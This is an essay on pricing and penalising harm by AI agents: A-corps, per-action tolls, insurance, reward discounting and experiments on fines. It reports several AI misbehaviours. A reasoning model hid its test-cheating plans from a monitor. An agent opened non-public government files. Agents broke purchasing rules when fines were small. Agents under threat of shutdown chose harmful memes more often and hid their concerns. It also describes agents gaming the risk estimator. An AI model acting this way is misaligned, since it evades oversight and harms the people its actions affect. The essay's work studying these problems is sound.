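Arbel and colleagues want the law to give agents property they can lose. They propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold assets, sign contracts and be sued. The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried this certificate, and anyone harmed by the action could trace it to the owner.

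In Arbel and colleagues' story about a household whose agents used a defense contractor's network, nobody could identify the agent that had authorized the connection. A certificate would have led investigators to an A-corp even if the agents no longer existed. Tracing agents this way depends on certificates being mandatory, and they don't expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily.

They also expect A-corps to respond to the threat of damages. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so the AI systems managing an A-corp would have reason to protect its assets. They would share control only with agents that had similar goals, and A-corps that chose these agents badly would tend to run out of resources. This argument assumes that the managers care about what happens after the current task. A manager that could achieve its goal today by spending everything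 would have no reason to save money for a lawsuit.

A-corps would still pay after harm occurs, so they could be judgment-proof like any other company. Owners would have an incentive to keep little money in their A-corps, though Arbel and colleagues would allow courts to hold owners responsible for harm the owners could reasonably have prevented. An A-corp might be more useful as an account from which somebody could collect a charge before harm occurs.

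| Arrangement | What is at stake | When the payer loses it | What the amount depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll on each action | Part of a fixed budget | Before the action | A cautious estimate of the possible loss |
| Trace-based premium | Money paid to an insurer | Around the time of the job | The expected claim, plus a charge for large losses |
| Deposit behind a promise | The provider's money | After someone proves a breach | The payout named in the promise |
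| Staked reputation | The agent's public score | After a default | The scoring rule |
| A-corp | The A-corp's assets | After harm and a judgment | The harm, up to the assets it owns |

### Choosing who pays

The deployer is usually the best party to charge because it chooses the agent, its permissions and how closely people supervise it. In the invoice example, the bookkeeping firm could save $95 per payment by restricting the agent to approved suppliers. A deployer can also choose a safer model. When Chen ran the database tasks without tolls, the average loss was $988 with GPT-4.1-mini, $1,013 with DeepSeek-V3.1 and $1,226 with GPT-5.4-mini. A deployer who paid for expected harm would save about $240 per run by choosing GPT-4.1-mini over GPT-5.4-mini, which might settle the choice if both did the work equally well. Developers of unusually dangerous models would then lose customers.

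A charge gives an agent an incentive only if the agent's choices depend on its budget. An agent trained or instructed to conserve the budget might look for a cheaper way to do the job. One that ignores its balance will continue until the budget runs out. Chen's software then blocks further priced actions, so the budget limits the damage even if it doesn't influence what the agent tries to do. In a test of three models on a live database, small budgets prevented losses with all three, but some models kept proposing priced actions more persistently than others after the first refusal.

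Charging the developer makes sense for faults that many deployers share. If a fault adds $10 of expected harm to each of 100,000 deployments, the total is $1 million. No deployer would pay more than $10 to remove it, but a developer facing the whole charge would spend $200,000 to do so. But the developer often can't tell whether a customer has connected the agent to a test database or a live one. A single charge per model, like a flat tax on oil tankers, wouldn't vary with the risk of each use. Splitting the charge could preserve both incentives if the developer paid for faults in the model and the deployer paid for how it used the model, but somebody would have to work out how much of the risk came from each.

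### What insurers cover

Insurance premiums could charge deployers in this way, but so far most don't. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that didn't mention AI, which the industry calls silent coverage. A company with such a policy may be insured when its agent makes a mistake, but it pays no more for giving the agent access to a live database than for letting it draft emails. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

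Insurers have started to exclude these losses. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. According to Trout and colleagues, state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of the exclusion forms submitted. The standard definition of generative AI covers any system that learns from data and creates content or responses, so the exclusions apply equally to a chatbot that suggests recipes and an agent that can transfer money.

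When an insurer excludes a risk, the deployer also pays no premium for it, so a deployer with few assets may now pay nothing for that risk before or after harm occurs.

Some insurers offer specialized policies instead. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes a market in which insurers specialize by type of loss. Munich Re focuses on models that perform worse than promised, Armilla and parts of Lloyd's on false output and wider AI liability, and Apollo ibott on autonomous systems. Trout and colleagues report that coverage limits reach at most $50 million and that the policies are expensive and often narrow. They think limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Trout, who also proposed the fee on training runs, works for a company that maintains one of the competing standards, so he has an interest in the market's growth.

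They recommend basing prices on tests of the customer's actual system, the safeguards it has and how much the customer uses it. They also say governments should require companies to disclose severe incidents and should encourage insurers to report how much AI risk they cover. Their recommendations for governments don't include compulsory insurance, so voluntary policies are likely to miss many judgment-proof deployers.

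### Estimating a moving and shared risk

An insurer can't quickly learn how to price a rare mistake. If an agent has made 10,000 payments without a loss, the true loss rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, so the correct charge for a $5,000 payment could be anywhere between nothing and $1.50. By the time the insurer has better data, the developer may have replaced the model. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks agents can complete has been doubling about every four months, so past claims soon become a poor guide to what agents do now. Tests can be repeated with each new model, but they don't measure losses in a customer's business.

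Some losses will also happen together. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $100,000 this year, expects to pay $1 million. If the losses are independent, it has less than 1 chance in 10,000 of paying more than $2.5 million. But if all the customers use the same model, and the whole risk comes from a 1 percent chance that a faulty update affects everybody, the insurer will pay either nothing or $100 million. The expected harm, and therefore the risk charge, would be the same in both cases, but the insurer would need far more money to survive the second. Xu and colleagues prove that adding customers doesn't remove this kind of risk.

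The danger is realistic because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments. For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model. The premium then leaves out a risk that deployers still impose on other people. Without detailed records, it may also be impossible to tell whether a loss came from the model or from how the customer set it up.

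### Ways around the price

Several actions together can be dangerous even if the risk of each one is estimated well. Chen's system approves payments below a fixed limit without a toll. If the limit is $500, an agent could send $5,000 in ten payments and pay no toll. Chen therefore has the software check the job's history and treat the pieces as one payment. This is much harder if ten agents at different companies each send one piece, because no single system has a record of all ten.

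Other combinations don't look like one large action. Finding a password, writing a short program and connecting to another computer may each be a normal part of an agent's work, but together they could be a break-in. Charging for the break-in before it happens would require the estimator to detect the plan from its first steps.

Adding harmless actions can also lower a price. In the database example, ten more file reads would lower both averages in the formula used by Xu and colleagues, reducing the estimated chance of failure from 13 to 8 percent even though the conversion would be just as dangerous. An insurer could prevent this by ignoring actions that score zero, but an agent or deployer trying to reduce its charges might find other gaps in the formula.

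An agent can benefit from errors in the pricing formula without understanding it. Suppose it can do a job in ten ways, each with an expected harm of $100, and the estimator independently prices each one at either $50 or $150 with equal probability. The prices are right on average, but an agent that always takes the cheapest option will pay $50 in about 999 cases out of 1,000, so the charge will cover only about half the harm. The more options the agent considers, the more likely it is to find one that is underpriced.

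Chen addresses one form of this problem, vague proposals. If the software can't determine exactly which action an agent is proposing, it considers up to five plausible interpretations and applies the highest toll among them. This removes the advantage of being vague, but it doesn't help when the estimator underestimates the danger of a clearly described action.

### Acts nobody sees

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in September. Nobody could have imposed a charge when the agent acted, because nobody who might have imposed or paid it knew what the agent had done.

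Better records alone might not have produced a charge either. Chen's system counts reads separately but puts no toll on them, and Chen leaves the pricing of privacy for later work. Xu and colleagues give reading a risk score of zero, yet 93 percent of the roughly 10,000 public security incidents they sorted by type of loss involved the exposure of private data or secrets. A system meant to cover such incidents would need to price what an agent reads as well as what it changes.

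Charging on discovery would have delayed the payment until August at the earliest and given the company a reason not to look. If a company has to pay $100,000 for each act it reports, and outsiders would discover a third of the acts it conceals, the penalty for concealment has to be more than $300,000 to make reporting worthwhile. Raising the charges on visible actions to make up for hidden ones would also make unrecorded actions even more attractive.

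A regulator could instead charge a company for letting its agents use the open internet. The fee would be based on the harm such agents are expected to do, including harm that nobody notices at the time. It could have been due before the agent reached the portal, and the company could have reduced it by limiting which sites its agents could visit. The regulator would have to estimate the number of unseen acts from those that eventually came to light, so the fee would probably be too low for agents that leave few traces.

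## How AI agents respond to delayed penalties and immediate charges

A fee for letting agents use the internet gives a company a reason to restrict them, but it changes what an agent tries to do only if the penalty reaches the agent. A developer can build the penalty into training to change how a model behaves. A deployer can tell a finished model about the penalty, or take away money or permissions while it works. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) divides penalties for colluding agents in much the same way. A fine becomes a negative reward for systems that are still learning, and a restriction on what they may do for agents built on language models.

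An AI model usually doesn't learn from a fine after its training ends. If an agent loses $5,000 of its owner's money on Monday, the same model runs again on Tuesday. It will have information about the loss only if somebody has added it to the agent's instructions or records.

### The discount factor in training

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high total. One attempt at a task is an episode. The total usually includes a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1:

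G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and so on. Penalties are negative rewards. If γ is 0.99, each step of delay reduces a penalty's remaining weight by 1 percent.

| Discount factor | Weight of a penalty 10 steps away | 100 steps away | 500 steps away | After the episode ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.66% | 0 |
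| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 61% | 0 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Suppose an agent's first action earns a reward of 1 but creates a 10 percent chance of losing 1,000 at step 500. The expected harm is 100, but a discount factor of 0.99 per step reduces it to 0.66. Because this is less than the reward, training will make the action more common, even though its expected harm before discounting is 100 times the reward.

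This kind of discounting applies per step, not per unit of time, and a software agent might take 500 steps in under an hour. Designers choose a discount factor below 1 largely for technical reasons, such as making learning more stable and keeping the total reward finite in tasks with no fixed end. Developers who train language models often set the factor to 1, so a penalty at the end of an episode keeps its full weight.

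No discount factor helps with harm that appears after the episode ends. An agent may finish writing a program in ten minutes, and a criminal may exploit a flaw in it a year later. Even when the loss happens during the episode, a discount factor of 1 doesn't identify the step that caused it. If a job of 500 steps ends badly, a simple training method makes all 500 a little less likely, and the system needs many more episodes to single out the dangerous one. It needs even more if that step leads to a loss only one time in a thousand.

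### Charging at the step that creates the risk

A designer can avoid the delay by subtracting the estimated expected harm from the reward at the step that creates it. In the example, the first action would get a reward of 1 minus a charge of 100, for a total of −99. The system would receive this signal every time it took the action, instead of only in the one episode out of ten that ended in a loss. The charge could also cover a break-in expected next year. The designer would have to leave the later loss out of the reward, or the harm would be counted twice, as it is when a company pays both a charge and damages.

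Several older training methods redistribute rewards in a similar way. RUDDER, which Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a second model to predict an episode's total reward from the steps taken so far. Each step's reward is then the change in that prediction. If the expected total falls from 50 to −50 when an agent opens an unsafe connection, that step receives a penalty of 100, and later steps that don't change the prediction receive nothing. But the predictor learns from finished episodes, so RUDDER can redistribute only losses that occurred within them.

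Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published another method, potential-based shaping, in 1999. The designer gives every situation s a score, Φ(s), called its potential. When the system moves from s to a new situation s′, it receives an extra reward of:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that these shaping rewards, which can speed up learning, never change which behavior is best. In the discounted total, the potential of each situation between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials at the start and the end remain. If the potential at the end is zero, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation, whatever the system does in between.

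That guarantee is a drawback for a risk charge. Suppose the designer gives dangerous situations a potential of −100. The agent loses 99 on entering one, but by the end of the episode it regains an equal amount, after discounting. Harm 500 steps away still counts for 0.66, and harm after the episode still counts for nothing. To make the agent avoid the danger, the designer has to charge the agent without a refund, which deliberately changes which behavior is best.

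Penalties for side effects can apply when an AI agent acts, before anyone is harmed. Around 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed penalizing a system for making other situations harder to reach, for example by breaking a vase. Alexander Turner and colleagues instead penalized a system for changing its ability to pursue goals other than its own. Both methods work without a list of everything that might go wrong, but neither measures how much people would mind, so permanently deleting a junk file or a patient's records could receive similar penalties.

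The penalty also depends on what the designer compares the outcome with. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the penalty compares the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, the robot can collect its reward and then avoid the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, since the vase would have broken anyway. They prevented this by comparing the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step.

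More recent work applies step-by-step judgment to language models. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar, one of the three researchers who had proposed pricing dangerous pathogen research, published a method called MONA with colleagues at Google DeepMind. An agent trained this way learns only from the reward at its current step and an overseer's estimate of how good that step will turn out to be, not from later results. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests, since these made the program more likely to pass, but MONA did not. However, an agent trained with MONA may also give up good long-term plans if the overseer fails to see their value.

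### Learning to satisfy the estimator

A system trained to avoid charges learns to lower the estimate of harm, which it can sometimes do without reducing the harm itself. Suppose the estimator charges 100 whenever an agent uses the command that deletes a database table. An agent that overwrites every row with blanks destroys the same data but incurs no charge. If it happens to overwrite a table during training, it receives more reward than when it deletes one, so training makes overwriting more common.

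A model in training is unusually likely to find actions that the risk estimator underprices, because it makes so many attempts. If the estimator misses one dangerous action in a thousand, a training run with a million dangerous actions will contain about a thousand that go uncharged. When the bookkeeping firm's agent picks the most underpriced way to do a job, it benefits from the estimator's mistake only on that job, whereas a model that learned to exploit the mistake in training will do so on every job for every customer.

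In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a reasoning model had been cheating on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem, and had often written down its plan to do so. They then penalized it when a monitoring model flagged its written reasoning as cheating. Because the model could avoid this penalty by leaving out the plan, it learned to do that and often went on cheating.

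Estimators also become less accurate outside the conditions they were developed in. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to decide whether to block an agent's choice of internet meme. Its accuracy was 97.5 percent on cases from the paper's own simulation but 78 percent on a separate collection of hateful memes. That was still much better than the larger models tested for comparison, but a system trained against it would have many errors to exploit.

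A developer can reduce the problem of agents exploiting errors in a risk estimator by keeping a second estimator out of training and using it only to check the result. If the first estimator shows that harm has fallen by 90 percent and the second shows 20 percent, the agent has probably learned to exploit the first one's errors. This check works less well if both estimators make the same errors.

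### How patient language models are

A deployed language model may discount the future differently from its training procedure, because it has also learned from human writing. In early 2025, researchers offered GPT-4o many choices between $1,000 immediately and a different sum one to sixty months later. They worked out how large the later sum had to be for the model to value the two equally. A hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and slowly later, fitted the answers closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Hyperbolic curves also fitted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. However, the main analysis left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

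Smaller open models were often inconsistent in how they valued delayed rewards. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 choices such as 11 dollars today or 25 dollars in a week, with delays of up to 180 days. Most showed no orderly discounting. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 accepted longer waits for less extra money than shorter ones. The 8-billion-parameter version was the clearest exception. It accepted longer waits only for more money, but how much more depended on whether it reasoned before answering.

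If a model has no consistent discount rate, nobody can calculate how much larger a late penalty would have to be to have the same effect as an early one. Such multipliers also fail for people who discount hyperbolically, but for them the calculation can at least be based on a discount curve.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that language models were more patient than people usually are. Using a standard questionnaire about choosing between money now and money later, they estimated the models' hyperbolic discount rates, k, at below 0.005 a day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, a penalty due in a year would keep at least 35 percent of its weight for a model and about 17 percent for a person. Reasoning before answering made one Qwen3 model more biased toward the present but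 a larger one more patient.

Researchers also traced these preferences inside a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, mainly to the upper half of its layers. Adding a pattern of numbers to the activity in one layer multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Developers might one day use this method to make an agent give delayed penalties more weight without changing the penalties themselves. So far the evidence that it works is only suggestive, and stronger versions of the intervention made the model's writing worse.

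Another of their tests checks whether a model takes account of timing. The model chooses between 20,000 dollars in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and is told that only money available by a certain deadline counts. With a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum can arrive in time. The small Qwen3 model still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option came first. Of the 30 models tested, only the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and two versions of GPT-5.4 got at least 95 percent right. The strongest models can therefore work out whether a payment will arrive in time, although the smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a shortcut that failed with longer deadlines.

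### From stated choices to tasks

It's not clear what these answers about money measure, since a model has nothing to spend it on. In one transcript from Tak and colleagues, a model had to choose between 20 and 30 dollars. It wrote that it should say it was indifferent because it could not receive money, then chose the 30 dollars. Another model, in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), chose 17 cents soon over 20 cents three weeks later, but switched to the later payment when the earlier one fell to 16 cents. Its explanation was that people often discount hyperbolically. It may have been imitating choices described in its training data, and an agent that imitates an impatient person in a questionnaire might not do so while fixing a database.

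A model's stated judgments about harm can also differ from its actions. In the meme experiment, models labeled 81 of 92 memes harmful when judging them on their own, but acknowledged harm in only 49 of the same 92 when choosing among memes under pressure to earn.

Some researchers have started to measure patience within a task. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent can take one point at any of 20 steps and stop, or wait until the end for two. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) runs a similar test on groups of agents. Both tests delay a reward rather than a penalty, though, and people tend to discount future losses less steeply than future gains.

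*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) studies something closer to a late penalty. Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each agent learns of the other's moves late, so an agent that betrays its partner can benefit for a while before the partner retaliates. But the delay also leaves both agents with old information, so the game can't separate the effect of late retaliation from the effect of confusion.

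No published experiment appears to give AI agents the same penalty at different delays. One would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could tell a purchasing agent that its company will certainly pay a $3,000 fine for breaking a rule, and vary only whether the fine is due today, in a year or in ten years. They would also need to say whether the company will still exist when the fine is due, because the agent might reasonably ignore a fine that nobody will collect.

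### Fines that make agents less careful

Existing experiments vary the size and likelihood of a penalty instead. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested 12 models as an agent that helps a company buy toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charges $2,800, and the cheapest with an environmental certificate charges $5,200. The agent's instructions mention a state regulation on purchases above $1,000, but only some versions specify that it requires certified suppliers.

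Some versions also include a $2,400 fine and a statement that an audit is unlikely. Even if the fine were certain, it would only cancel the saving, so an agent that minimized costs alone would buy from the cheapest supplier. The table shows how often six of the models chose a certified supplier.

| Model | Rule stated as a requirement, no fine | Requirement, small fine | Rule only mentioned, no fine | Only mentioned, small fine |
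|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% | 96% | 68% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |

The small fine made several models much less likely to follow the rule. Each figure comes from at most 25 runs and could be off by about 10 percentage points, but many of the drops are far larger. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, however, nearly always followed the rule, with or without a fine.

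A larger fine could reverse the effect. When the instructions stated a requirement and mentioned a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, Gemini 3 Flash went back to choosing a certified supplier every time. This suggests that it was comparing costs. If so, an accurate charge might guide its choices well, but a charge that was too low would be worse than not mentioning one.

Other parts of an agent's instructions can easily outweigh a price. When the fine was small, the rule was only mentioned, and an employee said the purchase was urgent, every model chose a certified supplier in 9 percent of runs or fewer. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked restored full compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash. News that another company had been fined raised compliance from 8 to 92 percent for Grok and from 12 to 80 percent for Gemini. Agents may respond more to a penalty they know has been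 imposed than to one that is only possible, which would be a reason to enforce rules quickly, but the experiment didn't vary how long ago the other company had paid.

### Other experiments with penalties

Punishment may also fail because agents target it poorly. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four agents play a ten-round sharing game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could keep them or put some in a common pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the group gained from contributions but each agent gained more by keeping its tokens. In one version, agents could also punish another agent by spending one token to take away three of its tokens.

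When people play this game, the option to punish raises contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens. With Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, the same option lowered contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Calling the payment a "fee" rather than a "punishment" made no consistent difference. Of the four labels Teo tried, "fee" produced the highest contributions from the 7-billion-parameter model and the lowest from the largest model.

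The agents often punished the wrong players. Three of the six models took more tokens from those who had contributed more, which gave nobody a reason to contribute. The game therefore doesn't show how agents would respond to a charge that reliably fell on selfish behavior. Qwen 2.5 is also an old model family, and the software that read the agents' answers sometimes recorded an unclear punishment as no punishment.

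In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), AI agents set prices for competing companies, and another language model acted as a warden that could fine them. The fines had little effect on price fixing, but they came to only a few percent of total profits and may have been too small to matter. The paper also mentions a study of a different market game in which penalties helped more, though profits stayed above the competitive level in both games.

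Newer models follow rules better, but it's hard to say whether fines are the reason. *Business Arena* (2026) fines agents that trade without the required approvals in a simulated marketplace. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 committed no violations that led to fines, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 17.4 violations and $39,650 in fines. There was no version of the market without fines for comparison, so the stronger models might simply be better at reading instructions. DeepSeek V4 Pro kept breaking the rules despite fines of about $2,300 per violation, so it seems to have learned little from them.

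The agents in the meme simulation had a more immediate reason to avoid harmful choices. They earned points by posting memes and were warned that the platform might remove harmful ones. Sakib and colleagues report that agents chose a harmful meme 63.3 percent of the time after a removal and 34.5 percent of the time after a round without one. Agents that tend to choose harmful memes also have more of them removed, so this difference doesn't show that removals encouraged harm. But if agents were learning from removals, the rate of harmful choices should have fallen over the rounds, and it showed no clear downward trend.

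The threat of elimination had a much clearer effect. When agents had to earn enough points to stay in the simulation, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 15 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39 to 61 percent. Charging an agent's budget could create the same pressure if the agent expects to be shut down when the money runs out. The agent would then have a reason to prefer profitable actions that are harmful but carry no charge.

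The threat of elimination also made agents less open about harm. GPT-5.1 mentioned a concern before every harmful choice under normal conditions, but before only 43 percent of them under this threat. An estimator that relied partly on the agent's own account of the danger would therefore charge less when the agent was behaving worse.

### When a charge reads as permission

A small fine has also reduced compliance among people. In 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published a well-known study of ten day-care centers in Israel where parents sometimes came late to collect their children. Six of the centers introduced a small fine for lateness. Late pickups there roughly doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents may have felt less guilty about being late when they were paying for it, or the fine may have shown them that nothing worse would happen.

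One version of the toner experiment includes something close to a price. Its instructions say that using a certified supplier is optional but that other suppliers may cost the company extra, and then mention the likely audit and the $7,200 fine. If "likely" means 70 percent, the expected fine is $5,040, more than twice the $2,400 saving. Gemini 3 Flash still chose a certified supplier in only 18 percent of runs, compared with 100 percent when the instructions required one and mentioned the same fine. GPT-OSS-120B, Nemotron 3 Super and Mistral Small chose one every time.

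Gemini's answers therefore depended on more than the expected cost. The permission seems to have decided them, even though the fine made the cheap supplier a bad deal. That is a serious problem for a risk charge, which lets an actor go ahead if it pays. With a model like this, charging the deployer may work better than telling the agent the price.

However, more rule-breaking doesn't always mean that pricing has failed. If parents who come late pay enough to cover a teacher's extra hour, everybody may be better off. The day-care fine was probably too low for that. If an uncertified supplier really did only $500 of environmental harm, an economist would want the agent to pay $500 and save $2,400. Okamoto and colleagues count any such purchase as a violation because they are testing whether agents obey a law, not whether the law is worth its cost.

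### Acts to forbid

Some acts should be forbidden even if someone is willing to pay to do them. In his 1984 article *Prices and Sanctions*, the legal scholar Robert Cooter defined a price as a payment for doing something permitted and a sanction as a penalty for doing something forbidden. He argued that officials should use prices when they can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is best, and sanctions when they know what people ought to do but can't easily measure the harm.

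Paying invoices is a good candidate for a price because a firm can estimate the loss from fraud, and no regulator knows how many invoices the firm ought to pay. Breaking into a network without permission is a poor candidate. The harm could be anything from an hour of a technician's time to a hospital losing its records, and the right number of such break-ins is zero. A company that wants its defenses tested can give permission.

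Charging for break-ins would also let the richest companies buy the most of them. If a developer expects to earn $50 million from what its agent finds and the estimator puts the harm at $10 million, the developer will pay the charge. Even if the estimate is right, the owner of the network that the agent breaks into has lost the right to refuse.

The deployer of a software agent can often enforce a prohibition without relying on how the agent responds to penalties. An agent without a password for the payroll system can't change anyone's salary, no matter how much it discounts the future or how urgent the request sounds. But blocking works only for acts that somebody has thought of, and an agent may find a way around the block. A company that fails to prevent a forbidden act could therefore owe a sanction well above the harm, so that it never treats the sanction as an ordinary business expense.

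Rules that forbid an act and rules that charge for a risky one need different wording in the agent's instructions. Okamoto and colleagues recommend stating rules as commands and, for models like Gemini 3 Flash, leaving out the amount of any fine. That makes sense for a forbidden act. But when an act is permitted but risky, the agent needs to know the price to tell when a $20 check is worth making, so the deployer has to state the price or decide in advance which actions need a check.
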